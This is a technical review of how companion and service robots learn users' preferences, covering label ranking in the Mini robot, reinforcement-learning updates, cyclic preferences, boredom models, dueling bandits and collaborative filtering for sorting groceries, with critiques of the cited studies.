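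The paper also mentions that some datasets may contain inconsistencies, and the three that did best deserve a closer look. Respondents scored six kinds of information from 0 to 5, so they could avoid ties only by using every score exactly once. Most people presumably gave some of them equal scores, and the paper says the team broke such ties at random.

No method can predict the order of a tied pair when the tie is broken at random. The prediction agrees with the random order half the time, so on average the pair adds nothing to tau. Six items make 15 pairs, so if each person had just one tied pair, the best possible average tau would be 14/15, or about 0.93. A tau of 0.98 would require most respondents to have no ties among the six kinds of information, which is hard to believe.

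Perhaps the software did not break the ties at random. If it left tied activities in the order of the questionnaire, for example, many people would have similar rankings, and a forest could easily learn that order. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why videos and music did not benefit in the same way. Until someone checks the data, the values near 1 are poor evidence that Mini can predict a stranger's tastes. Pairwise comparison has a clear advantage only on the rankings with those values.

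The paper also does not report how well a single ranking by popularity, the same for every user, would have done. If nearly everyone prefers the weather forecast to opinion articles, a method can rank that pair correctly without knowing anything about the user. The values for photos, audiobooks and the three categories look respectable, but without this comparison we cannot tell how much the 21 features contribute to them.

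### From predicted scores to an activity

Mini does not always start the activity at the top of its ranking, since hearing a proverb every day would soon become tiresome. The prediction gives each item a score between 0 and 5, and the robot draws an item at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. It uses the Boltzmann formula. For an item *a* with score *R(a)*, among *N* items, the probability is

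$$p(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)/T}}{\sum_{b=1}^{N} e^{R(b)/T}}$$

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the scores matter. For the woman in the village, the scores are 2.34 for multimedia, 1.54 for information and 0.98 for games. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Multimedia | Information | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
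| 100 | 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.331 |

Mini normally uses a temperature of 0.1, which almost guarantees that it chooses multimedia. Occasionally it switches to 100 and chooses practically at random, so that the user also tries other things. Even at 0.1, its choices vary somewhat when scores are close. Between two items whose scores differ by 0.05, Mini would choose the higher-scoring one about 62% of the time and the other about 38%.

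The robot applies the formula at each level of the hierarchy, choosing a category, then a type where there is one, then an activity. This makes its exploration less even than it appears. At a temperature of 100, it chooses games a third of the time, so each of the three games has a chance of about one in nine. To reach a particular music style, it must choose multimedia, then music, then that style out of seven, a chance of about one in 126. The robot could therefore take a long time to discover by chance that a user loves flamenco.

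Users rate how readily they take the initiative on a scale from 1 to 5, and this rating determines how much Mini decides. The robot makes all the choices for users near 1, and shows users near 5 touch-screen menus with their predicted favourites at the top. For users in between, the robot and the user are equally likely to make the choice at every level. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues expect this mixed mode to work best over time, but they did not test it against the others.

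### Did people notice the personalisation?

To find out whether people appreciate these choices, the team invited 22 people to spend about ten minutes with Mini. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about their features. The robot then picked three activities for each person, using its predictions for 11 people and choosing at random for the other 11. Afterwards, everyone answered six questions, such as how well each activity suited them and whether the robot seemed to know something about them.

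The group with the personalised robot gave higher combined ratings (Mann–Whitney *U* = 16.5, *p* = 0.003). The test compares every person in one group with every person in the other, and the person with the personalised robot gave the higher rating in about 86% of the 121 comparisons, counting ties as half. That group also found the robot more likeable and more intelligent, but there was no significant difference in how humanlike, lively or safe it seemed.

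With 11 people in each group and a ten-minute session, the experiment gives little evidence of how large the benefit would be for other users or whether it would last into a second month. A more serious problem is that the comparison was with random choice. A robot that offered everyone the activities most popular in the survey might also have beaten random choice. In Andriella and colleagues' terms, that would be adaptation to people in general, and the experiment can't separate it from personalisation. A third group that was offered the most popular activities would have distinguished the two.

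The survey respondents also poorly represent the older adults Mini is intended for. Their mean age was 29.5, with a standard deviation of 12.6, and 96% were Spanish. These figures mean that at most about one in nine respondents was over 65, and probably far fewer were. Mini therefore has little data from people close in age to an 80-year-old user. The user study had a wider spread of ages, with a mean of 41, but the paper does not report results for older participants separately. The risk of stereotypes that Andriella and colleagues describe is greatest here, because Mini's first guess relies on traits such as age, gender and education.

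### Getting to know the user

The survey-based prediction was meant as a starting point. *A Preference Learning System for the Autonomous Selection and Personalization* (Maroto-Gomez, Villarroya and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger plan. Mini builds a profile of the user by talking to her, predicts her favourite activities from it, corrects the prediction as she uses the robot, and uses the prediction to select activities.

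To build a profile, the robot has to know whom it is talking to and ask her about herself. *Active learning based on computer vision and human–robot interaction* describes a version of Mini that recognises users by their faces and learns the rest by interacting with them. Maroto Gómez tested this kind of interview with 49 people. Some answered the questions in an online form, while others answered them in a conversation with either a businesslike Mini or a cheerful one. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the form scored 71 and the two robots scored 83 and 82. The cheerful robot talked more. People found it more engaging at first, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the interview.

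There were 49 questions, which is a lot to ask a new user before starting an activity. Some were about the robot's own activities. If a user has already said how much she likes flamenco, the robot doesn't need to predict it from her age and education. The prediction is most useful for someone who will answer a few questions about herself but not questions about a long list of activities.

### Correcting the first guess

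To correct its scores, Mini uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward after each action. Each activity has a score *Q*. After the activity ends, the robot works out a reward *r* and moves the score part of the way towards it:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q)$$

The *learning rate* *α* is the share of the gap between the current score and the new rating that one update closes. If an activity has a score of 5 and the user rates it 1, an *α* of 0.25 lowers the score to 4. A second rating of 1 lowers it to 3.25, and after ten such ratings it is 1.23. With *α* at 0.5, the score falls to 2 after two ratings. A higher rate lets the robot follow a change of taste sooner, but it also makes the score move further after one unusual rating.

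The reward can come from *explicit feedback*, in which the robot asks the user to rate the activity, or from *implicit feedback*, in which it judges from her behaviour. For the implicit reward, Mini adds 2 points if the user chose the activity herself, 2 if she did not cancel it and 1 if she spent about as long on it as other people do. Some typical cases show how this works:

| What happened | Implicit reward |
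|---|---|
| She chose it and finished it in the usual time | 5 |
| The robot chose it and she finished it in the usual time | 3 |
| She chose it but soon cancelled it | 2 |
| The robot chose it and she soon cancelled it | 0 |

An activity that the robot proposes can score at most 3, however much the user enjoys it. A song she dislikes also scores 3 if she politely sits through it. Implicit feedback requires no effort from her, but under these rules it cannot distinguish an activity she unexpectedly enjoys from one she finishes out of politeness.

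Maroto Gómez tried three versions in a pilot with eight people and 15 activities, which included photos of sad moments and recordings of noise that he expected people to dislike. Three people had a robot that used only ratings, three had one that used only behaviour, and two had one that used both. Everyone completed at least 14 sessions of 20 minutes. He compared the learned scores with the ratings each person had given in a survey beforehand.

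The version with both kinds of feedback came closest. Its root mean squared error (roughly the typical size of a mistake), calculated from the individual values in the thesis, was about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.1 for each of the other versions. But the two people in that group also had more updates, about 18 per activity on average, compared with 12 with behaviour only and 10 with ratings only, where the robot asked its question after just half of the activities. Every score started at 5, so extra updates alone would have helped to lower the scores of unpopular activities. One participant had given Latin music a 2 in the survey, but the robot updated that score only once and it was still 5 at the end.

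The Madrid group repeated the comparison with 24 students, eight for each version, over at least five sessions of 20 minutes. This time, the ratings-only robot asked for a rating after every activity. The robot that used both kinds of feedback again had the smallest error, 0.77 points, against 1.36 for ratings alone and 1.66 for behaviour alone. Its learned preferences also agreed best with the students' stated ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ratings alone. With behaviour alone, the correlation over all activities was not significant.

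Surprisingly, ratings alone did worse than the mixture. The study compared the robot's results with the students' own earlier ratings, so a robot that simply asks students for ratings should come very close to matching them. Some students may have changed their minds after hearing the songs and seeing the videos. A robot that learned their new opinions would then be marked wrong. With only eight people in each group, a few such students could account for much of the difference.

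This test did not use Mini's survey-based predictions. As in the pilot, every score started at 5, and the researchers left combining the scores with the predictor for future work. Nobody has yet shown how much sooner the robot finds a new user's favourites when it starts from the survey instead of from equal scores. A resident would notice that difference in her first week, and measuring it would require only two groups of users, one with each starting point.

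Maroto-Gómez, Álvarez-Arias and colleagues (2025) note in *A Robot Companion with Adaptive Object Preferences and Emotional Responses Enhances Naturalness* that the way the robot collected feedback in the earlier feedback trial did not affect how engaged people were. This is encouraging for a robot that asks many questions, though a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

### A robot with likes of its own

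Despite its title, the 2025 paper is about the robot's own preferences and does not extend Mini's ability to learn what its user likes. Mini acts as a virtual pet that gets hungry, thirsty and bored, and the user looks after it by holding up cards that stand for food, drinks and toys. Each object's score rises when the robot needs that object and falls when the user offers it too often. The update rule is the same as for the activities, but the reward comes from the robot's simulated needs.

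In the experiment, 35 people from the university interacted with two identical-looking robots. One accepted or refused objects according to its needs alone. The other also had likes and dislikes, and reacted with joy, anger or disgust. The team set these preferences in advance because the session was short. People rated the expressive robot as more lifelike and more intelligent, but not as more likeable or sociable. The paper contradicts itself about which robot most people preferred. One passage says that 25 of the 35 chose the plain robot, while the abstract, the participants' comments and the discussion all say most people preferred the expressive one. Some of those who preferred the plain robot found its requests easier to understand, and a few were uncomfortable when the expressive one got angry with them.

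## What a ranking of a fixed set of items cannot say

Mini, the robot that predicts a new user's favourite activities, ranks seven styles of music. Three items can be ordered in six ways, but seven can be ordered in 5,040 ways. The 471 people in Mini's survey could give at most 471 different orders, so more than nine in ten of the possible orders never appear in the training data.

Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because every respondent's ranking helps train all 21 of Mini's music classifiers. But the classifiers' answers then have to form a single order, and sometimes they don't. Even a correct order leaves out information a drinks robot needs, such as how much Ines prefers coffee to tea, or whether she will still want coffee after a month of drinking it daily.

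### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose Ines ranks three drinks at three times of day:

| Time | Her order |
|---|---|
| Morning | coffee, tea, juice |
| Afternoon | tea, juice, coffee |
| Evening | juice, coffee, tea |

Coffee is above tea in two of the three orders, tea is above juice in two, and juice is above coffee in two. Each order is consistent by itself, but the majorities form a *cycle*, so any single order of the three drinks contradicts at least one of these majorities.

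This cycle comes from pooling different times of day, so a robot can avoid it by recording the hour. Other cycles come from errors in separately trained classifiers such as Mini's. Some may reflect a person's real preferences, since Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that researchers commonly observe such inconsistent choices in people and animals.

The robot still has to serve something. Suppose its classifiers give coffee a 90% chance of beating tea, tea a 60% chance of beating juice, and juice a 55% chance of beating coffee. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025) compare several ways to turn such probabilities into an order in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*. Copeland's method counts wins, like Mini's voting. Each drink wins once, so all three tie. The method's weakness is that it ignores how narrow or clear each win is.

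Borda counting can use the probabilities themselves. Coffee scores 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, juice 0.55 + 0.4 = 0.95 and tea 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Coffee comes first, which is reasonable because it loses only narrowly to juice and beats tea easily. But the full order of coffee, juice, tea contradicts two of the three classifiers, while coffee, tea, juice would contradict only one. The robot brings coffee under either order.

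Wang and colleagues also adapt Copeland's method so that a close result counts as a draw and each item gets half a point. If a win requires a probability above 70%, coffee gets 1.5 points, juice 1 and tea 0.5. On standard benchmarks, simple scoring methods like this generally did better than the established, more complicated method when the training rankings were incomplete.

### Leaving a pair undecided

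A classifier that gives a 55% chance that someone prefers juice to coffee is close to guessing, and the robot may do better to leave that pair unranked. Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, predict a preference only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

They improve on an earlier method that estimates each pair's probability separately and raises the threshold for keeping a preference until no cycle remains. In the example, a threshold of 55% removes the preference for juice over coffee. The remaining preferences, coffee over tea and tea over juice, imply coffee over juice, so the method adds that preference too, even though the classifiers gave it only a 45% chance of being right.

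Cheng and Hüllermeier avoid such repairs by starting from a probability for every complete ranking. One way to get these is the Mallows model, which scatters rankings around a central order. Another is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which gives each item a positive weight *v* and fills the ranking from the top. At each step, the chance that an item comes next is its share of the weight still left. The probability that item *a* ranks above item *b* is then

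$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_b}$$

With weights of 6 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for juice, coffee beats tea with probability 0.67, tea beats juice with 0.75 and coffee beats juice with 0.86. Cheng and Hüllermeier prove that, with either model and the usual measures of distance between rankings, any threshold from one half upwards gives a consistent set of preferences. The robot can therefore choose how cautious to be:

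| Threshold | Preferences predicted | Share of pairs decided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | coffee over tea, coffee over juice, tea over juice | 100% |
| 0.7 | coffee over juice, tea over juice | 67% |
| 0.8 | coffee over juice | 33% |
| 0.9 | none | 0% |

At 0.7, the robot can rule out juice and ask Ines whether she would like coffee or tea. At 0.9, it makes no predictions, and therefore no mistakes. Cheng and Hüllermeier therefore measure both how many pairs a method decides and how well those decisions agree with the true ranking. They report that their method usually balances the two better than the earlier one, but they show results for only one dataset. The consistency also comes from the model's assumptions, so if Ines's choices really do form a cycle, neither model can represent them.

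An undecided pair can also mean that Ines likes the two drinks equally. Wang and colleagues doubt that people can order every pair of items, and they let several items share a place in the ranking. Their format treats equally liked items the same as items that nobody can compare. A robot should distinguish the two cases, because if Ines likes coffee and tea equally, the robot can bring either, but if it doesn't know which she prefers, it has a reason to ask.

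### One order for every hour

Suppose Ines wants coffee 60% of the time and juice the other 40%. The best fixed ranking puts coffee first, and a robot that follows it brings her the wrong drink 40% of the time. More data won't help, because no other fixed ranking does better. But if she always wants coffee in the morning and juice in the afternoon, a robot that takes the time of day into account can bring the right drink every time.

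Label ranking can handle this, since it predicts an order from whatever features it receives. Mini's features describe the user but not the occasion, so its first prediction is the same at breakfast and at bedtime. Adding the hour to the features would let the same methods learn a different order for each part of the day.

The remedy needs more data. A robot that distinguishes three parts of the day, weekdays from weekends, and whether the person is alone has 12 kinds of occasion to learn about. Sixty orders give it an average of five for each kind, and probably none for some. The robot also needs to measure whatever the person's choice depends on. If Ines has coffee after a bad night and juice after a good one, and the robot has no data on her sleep, it will still be wrong 40% of the time.

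### The same order with different values

Suppose Ines and a housemate both rank coffee first, tea second and juice third. Ines values the drinks at 10, 9 and 0, and her housemate values them at 10, 1 and 0. The tea is ready, but the coffee will take a while, and each of them would lose 2 points by waiting.

| | Tea now | Coffee after a wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Tea |
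| Housemate | 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Coffee |

The robot should bring Ines her tea and let her housemate wait. It can't work this out from their rankings, which are identical, even if it predicts them perfectly. The same problem arises whenever the better item costs more, takes longer or might not be available.

Some label-ranking methods calculate a score for each item. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe several, including the linear formulas that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison. But if the training data contain only orders, scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit them as well as scores of 10, 1 and 0, so the scores don't measure how strongly a person prefers one item to another. A classifier's probability doesn't measure this either. If Ines finds coffee slightly better than tea and always chooses it, the classifier should give coffee a probability close to 100%.

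Repeated choices can show how strong a preference is if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With Plackett–Luce weights of *e* raised to the power of each drink's value, Ines would choose coffee over tea about 73% of the time, and her housemate would more than 99.9% of the time. Methods that score items by their features often make a similar assumption, but it fails for someone who chooses consistently even when their preference is weak.

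Another remedy is to include the waiting time in the items. The robot could ask each person to rank "tea now" against "coffee in ten minutes", and the answer would settle this case without any numbers. But waits of five and twenty minutes would each need another item, so the list would soon become very long. Asking for ratings, as Mini's survey did, is simpler, and the ratings contain some information about how strongly people prefer one item to another, which the rankings leave out.

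### Favourites that wear out

A person can also tire of her favourite item. Baraka and Veloso (2015) studied this problem in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, using CoBot, a mobile service robot that can greet people with different light animations. At each visit, the robot chooses one animation from a fixed set, and the person rates the visit. Baraka and Veloso describe three types of user.

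The "conservative" user has one favourite and likes an occasional surprise. She rates the favourite highly for several visits, then her ratings fall steadily. After one different animation, the robot can return to the favourite. The "consistent but fatigable" user has several favourites, wants a long run of each and doesn't like surprises. The "erratic" user has no favourite and wants a change with the same probability at every visit. If that probability is 8%, she wants a new animation after 12.5 visits on average. A ranking is no use for her because her satisfaction depends on when the robot changes the animation, not on which one it chooses.

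For the first two types, the robot first shows all the animations in random order to find the favourites. It then repeats a favourite until the average of recent ratings starts to fall, and records how long that took. In a simulation where the conservative user got bored after 20 to 30 visits, the robot's estimate was about 21 to 31. But the simulated users followed the model exactly, and the robot was given each user's type in advance. Learning would also be slow in an office, because with eight animations and ten trials of each, a robot that visits once a day needs 80 days just to find the favourites.

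Mini's method of correcting its scores does not account for boredom. The robot would treat a song she has heard too often as one she dislikes, and the score would recover only if the robot happened to play the song again after a break.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization*, handle changing tastes by discounting older evidence. This suits lasting changes, such as giving up coffee. Boredom with an item is temporary, so the robot also needs to know how long ago it last offered that item.

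*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) models how people tire of repeated suggestions. It uses data from ElliQ, a commercial home robot that suggests about 150 activities to older people. In the model, each person has a boredom threshold *t* and a liking *q* for every activity. They always refuse an activity if it was last suggested *t* or fewer sessions ago, and otherwise accept it with probability *q*. The robot first searches for *t* by trying longer and shorter gaps, then estimates *q* while keeping to the gap it found.

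Zvi and Kaminka tested this on simulated users built from the data of 117 real ones. Each session ended when the user first refused an activity. With learned gaps, users accepted an average of 4.6 activities per session, compared with 2.5 under a similar method that ignored boredom. The likings came from real data, but most of the thresholds were drawn at random, and the simulated users followed the model's own rule. The result shows that the method can find boredom thresholds if people have them, but not that real people behave this way.

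The search for the gaps took 562 sessions on average. That is about nine months at two sessions a day, or seven weeks at twelve. Knowing the approximate thresholds could shorten the search, and Zvi and Kaminka suggest getting them from similar users.

A separate trial with 34 real users tested a simpler approach, in which the robot learned which activities people accepted but the company set the same minimum gaps for everyone in advance. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the company's existing rules. The improvement more likely comes from learning what people accept, since the existing system apparently used fixed gaps as well, although Zvi and Kaminka take the result as evidence that boredom matters.

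### Learning from choices between two options

Many people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to rate either one with a number. *Dueling bandits* are methods that learn from such choices while the robot is in use. The word "bandits" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to divide her money between trying unfamiliar machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the dueling version, the robot offers two options at a time and learns only which one the person chose.

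Schneider and Kummert (2017) tested this in *Exploring Embodiment and Dueling Bandit Learning for Preference Adaptation in Human-Robot Interaction* with 53 people recruited on a university campus, with an average age of 25. The system had to learn how each person ranked five kinds of exercise: strength, cardio, endurance, stretching and relaxation. In each of 20 rounds, it selected two kinds, randomly picked one of six exercises from each, and asked which the person preferred. The process took about ten minutes.

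The system selected the pair using *double Thompson sampling*, which records wins and losses for every pair of options and draws a plausible winning probability at random from each record. It uses these draws to find a promising option and a strong challenger. A short record allows a wide range of probabilities, so the method keeps returning to pairs that are still uncertain. It would normally settle more and more on the apparent favourite, but Schneider and Kummert left that part out because they wanted only to gather information. At the end, the system ranked the five kinds of exercise by how many of the others each one beat.

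Eighteen people used only a computer, 18 saw a virtual version of the small humanoid robot Nao on the screen, and 17 had a real Nao beside the computer. The three groups' average satisfaction with the learned ranking was 3.3, 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5, respectively, but the differences were not statistically significant. People found both versions of the robot more likeable than the computer alone, but they did not find them more intelligent.

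Schneider and Kummert also compared the learned rankings with random ones, and the learned rankings did significantly better on both measures in all three groups. One of the measures counts how many items a ranking wrongly places above the person's favourite. A random order of five items has two such errors on average.

That is a low bar, and the test also favored the system. Participants saw the learned ranking first and could give their own order if they were dissatisfied. The researchers used the resulting rankings as the correct answers, so a person who accepted the system's ranking presumably counted as a perfect match, even if she would have given a different order without seeing it.

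The study also didn't compare its method with a simpler one. If a person's answers are consistent, seven well-chosen comparisons are enough to sort any five items, and the person could probably write down the order in under a minute. The extra questions may be useful when answers vary, as they could here because the exercises changed from round to round. But no participant exercised with the robot, so the study can't show whether the ranking would still suit them after a month of training. *Comparing Robot and Human guided Personalization* (Schneider and Kummert, 2020) later found that people saw an exercise robot that adapted by itself as more competent and trustworthy than one they adjusted themselves. That is a reason to let the robot do the learning, but the finding concerns people's impressions, not the accuracy of the ranking.

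Dueling bandits share some of the earlier problems. Many of them look for the option that beats all the others, which doesn't exist when preferences form a cycle. The standard version also assumes that the context stays the same, though *contextual* dueling bandits can take features such as the hour into account. Long lists are harder to deal with. ElliQ's 150 activities make 11,175 pairs, far more than anyone will compare. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li) notes that dueling bandits remain inefficient when people give little feedback.

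### Adding a drink to the list

Context features, abstention and boredom thresholds all improve the robot's choice among drinks it already knows, but they don't help it rank hot chocolate when the kitchen starts to stock it. Adding an item to a list of *m* items takes *m* new pairwise classifiers, one for each old item. For four drinks, the total rises from six classifiers to ten. An eighth style of music would require seven more forests for Mini. Training them is quick, but nobody in the survey rated the new style, so the team would have to collect more ratings.

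Learning from choices makes it easier to add a new item to one person's ranking. If Ines has a settled order of four drinks, the robot can place a fifth by asking her at most three questions, starting near the middle of the list. But her answers apply to only one kind of occasion. With 12 kinds, the robot might need 36 questions, and another 36 for the next new drink.

These questions are necessary because the items are only names. The robot may have hundreds of records of Ines choosing hot drinks in the evening, but it has no way to connect them with hot chocolate. The same limit slows its learning about familiar items. If Ines is tired of coffee, she probably doesn't want an espresso either, but a robot with one boredom threshold per name has to learn that separately.

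*Dyad ranking* removes this limit by describing both the situation and the item. A dyad is a situation paired with an item, such as "evening, hot chocolate". *Dyad Ranking Using Plackett-Luce Models Based on Joint Feature Representations*, by Schäfer and Hüllermeier, describes a version that multiplies every feature of the situation by every feature of the item and learns a weight for each product. Caffeine could then raise a drink's score in the morning and lower it at night, and hot chocolate would get a score for both times before anyone had ordered it. In several experiments, Schäfer and Hüllermeier found that describing the items improved the predictions. But the description has to include what the person cares about. If it covers heat, caffeine and sweetness but not milk, the robot will recommend hot chocolate to someone who can't stand the taste of milk.

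## Sorting shelves with the help of other people's habits

Groceries are hard to describe in a way that covers everything a person cares about, because where people keep them depends on use, shape, habit and upbringing. *Collaborative filtering* avoids the need for such a description by predicting one person's tastes from those of people who agree with her about other things, much as an online shop recommends a book because customers with similar purchases bought it. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) uses this method to predict which groceries a person wants on the same shelf, so that a robot can put her shopping away.

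### A table with most of its cells empty

Kitchens have different cupboards, so a rule that sugar goes on the second shelf doesn't carry over to another kitchen. Abdo and colleagues therefore predict preferences about pairs of objects, such as whether sugar belongs with tea. They used a crowdsourcing service to ask 1,284 people whether they would put two items on the same shelf, using 179 pairs drawn from 22 kinds of groceries. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

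The answers form a table with a row for each pair and a column for each person. Each person answered about 30 questions, so only 16% of the cells are filled. About 48% of the answers were "no", 29% "maybe" and 23% "yes", and people often disagreed about the same pair.

*Matrix factorisation* fills the empty cells. It gives every pair a short list of numbers, called *latent factors*, and every person a list of the same length. The predicted answer of person *j* about pair *i* is

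$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + b_i + b_j + \mathbf{s}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}_j$$

Here *μ* is the mean of all the known answers. The bias *b_i* measures how far answers about this pair tend to lie above or below the mean, and *b_j* does the same for the person's answers. The last term multiplies each of the pair's factors, **s**, by the person's matching factor, **t**, and adds the products.

In this example, the mean answer of about 0.38 comes from the survey, and the other numbers are invented. People like the pair of tea and sugar more than most pairs, so its bias is +0.20. Ines says "no" slightly more often than other people, so her bias is −0.05. If the pair's factors are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and hers are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, the last term is 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30. Her housemate has the same bias and factors, except that his first factor is −0.8.

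| | Mean | Pair bias | Personal bias | Factors | Prediction | Nearest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.38 | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Housemate | 0.38 | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0.13 | No |

Nobody decides in advance what the factors stand for. The learning program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the squared errors on the known answers, with a small penalty on large values to limit over-fitting. Pairs that people treat alike end up with similar factors. In the survey data, the pair coffee and honey had factors similar to those of tea and sugar, and pasta and tomato sauce had factors similar to those of pancakes and maple syrup. This suggests that people often store things together because they use them together, although the program had no information about how people use them.

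Abdo and colleagues used three factors. With 6, 9 or 15 factors, the program reproduced the known answers more closely but predicted hidden ones less well, especially when it had few answers from the person. Even with three factors and a bias, the program has to estimate four numbers from about 30 answers.

### Evidence from a new person

When Ines moves in, her column is empty. The formula then reduces to the mean plus the pair's bias, so the robot predicts roughly the average answer for each pair. To do better, it needs some evidence from her.

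The robot can learn from how the user has already arranged her shelves. It records a 1 for each pair of objects on the same shelf and a 0 for each pair on different shelves, so seven objects already in place give it 21 answers. It can also ask her about pairs of objects. To avoid asking nearly the same question twice, it sorts the pairs into groups with similar factors, one group for each question it may ask, and picks a pair at random from each group.

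The robot then keeps everything it has learned about the pairs and estimates only Ines's own four numbers. This took 10 to 20 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, compared with about four seconds to relearn the whole table. With at least 750 people in the table, the shortcut was no less accurate than relearning it.

### From pairs to shelves

Predictions about pairs can conflict. The robot may predict that Ines wants pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. To resolve such conflicts, the robot links every two objects in a network, using its prediction for the pair as the link's weight. It then looks for the division into shelves that cuts links with the smallest total weight.

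Suppose the weights are 0.9 for pasta and rice, 0.8 for pasta and sauce, and 0.2 for rice and sauce, and there are two shelves to fill. Putting the sauce by itself breaks links with a total weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Putting the rice by itself breaks 1.1, and putting the pasta by itself breaks 1.7, so the sauce gets its own shelf.

This criterion alone would put everything on one shelf, since that breaks no links, so the robot estimates the number of shelves separately. It arranges the weights in a matrix called the graph Laplacian and counts the eigenvalues close to zero. This count is roughly the number of groups with only weak links between them. If the cupboard has fewer shelves than that, the robot uses them all and merges some groups.

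With many objects, finding the best division takes too long, so the robot approximates it with *spectral clustering*. The eigenvectors of the same matrix give each object coordinates that place strongly linked objects close together. A standard clustering program then groups the objects by distance.

In a test of this step alone, 16 people answered the question for all 55 pairs of 11 objects, and the program computed shelves from their actual answers. Five accepted the result unchanged, and on average people moved two objects. So even a robot that predicted every pair correctly would misplace some of the shopping. Abdo and colleagues note that people's answers were often inconsistent, which makes the number of shelves hard to estimate.

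### An object that nobody has rated

Hot chocolate has no row in the table, so it has no factors. For such objects, the robot uses the category trees of online shops. It measures the similarity of two products as the depth of their closest shared category divided by the average depth of the products. If hot chocolate and coffee are both at level five and share a category at level four, their similarity is 0.8. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) gives the example of cake mix, which the robot can place with flour because shops list both under baking.

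The robot then corrects the shop's categories with what it has learned about Ines. Suppose it wants to predict whether she would keep hot chocolate with sugar, and the shop gives those two a similarity of 0.4. The shop also gives coffee and sugar 0.4, but Ines said "yes" to that pair, so the shop's figure was 0.6 too low. For flour and sugar the shop gives 0.6 and she said "maybe", so that figure was 0.1 too high. Hot chocolate resembles coffee (0.8) more than flour (0.4), so the coffee correction gets twice the weight:

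$$0.4 + \frac{0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.1}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.77$$

The nearest answer is "yes". The robot repeats the calculation with several shops and gives more weight to those that best predict the answers Ines has already given.

### How often the robot was right

To test the predictions for pairs, Abdo and colleagues took 50 people at a time, gave the program a few of each person's answers and hid the rest. They report an *F-score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most predictions of an answer are right and the method finds most cases of that answer. With 8 well-chosen questions the F-score was 0.60, and with 20 it was 0.63. When the questions were chosen at random, it took about 12 to reach 0.60. Predicting the average answer for each pair scored 0.45 at best.

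The next table breaks down the predictions when the program had 12 answers from each person.

| Method | Exactly right | Wrong by half a point | Yes and no reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 64.6% | 32.9% | 2.5% |
| Average answer | 49.8% | 47.6% | 2.6% |

Predicting the average answer is hardly more accurate than always predicting "no", which would be right about 48% of the time. It rarely confuses yes with no, but only because it so often predicts "maybe". It found 19% of the pairs that people wanted together, compared with 49% for collaborative filtering.

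To test the robot on unfamiliar objects, the researchers deleted all the answers about one kind of grocery at a time. The shops' categories gave no useful link for bread or candy, so the robot couldn't make predictions about them. For the other 20 kinds, the F-score averaged 0.61, almost as high as for familiar objects.

A separate experiment with toys had a much higher F-score, 0.98, but it is weak evidence. Only 15 people took part, and the researchers turned their answers into 750 columns by making 50 partial copies of each person's answers. The paper doesn't mention removing a person's copies before testing on that person. Each copy holds about a quarter of the person's answers, so the 50 copies together almost certainly contain all of them, and the program may largely have looked them up.

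In the more realistic test, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. The researchers then removed some objects and had the program put them back, using the survey as its data on other people's preferences. The program chose the wrong shelf 19% of the time when one object was missing and 41% of the time when ten were. Over the same range, using average answers gave error rates from 36% to 54%, and random placement gave more than 72%. But once 12 objects were missing, average answers did better than personal predictions, apparently because the five remaining objects were too little evidence of someone's taste.

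People also find this task hard. Fifteen other people tried to complete the same strangers' shelves by looking at the objects already there. They misplaced 7% of the objects when two were missing and 33% when ten were. The program did somewhat worse, though each human error rate comes from only 15 attempts.

Finally, the team ran the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. In each of 25 runs, it had to fetch two objects from a table and return them to shelves that already held 15 others, arranged as a survey participant had chosen. It predicted the right shelf for 82% of the objects, about what the earlier test would suggest when so few objects are missing from the shelves. The objects on the table carried printed markers and the robot had a labelled map, so the trial didn't test whether it could recognise groceries in an untidy kitchen.

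### New people, new groceries and other rooms

To work for a new user, the method needs data from several hundred other people, plus about eight answers or a reasonably full set of shelves from the user. Some of those other people must also have similar habits. If Ines sorts her cupboard by the colour of the packaging and almost nobody else does, no combination of three factors will describe her well.

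Collaborative filtering can handle new items as long as a shop lists them near something familiar. This gives it an advantage over the ranking methods that treat items only as names, although the advantage comes from the shops' categories rather than from other people's habits.

The formula does not include context, so Ines has the same set of factors for the kitchen, the garage and a holiday flat. She may keep the sugar next to the tea for most of the year and next to the flour in December, when she bakes every weekend, but the table has only one cell for each of those pairs. Giving her a separate column for each room or season would allow for such differences, but the robot would then have to collect new evidence about her for each column.

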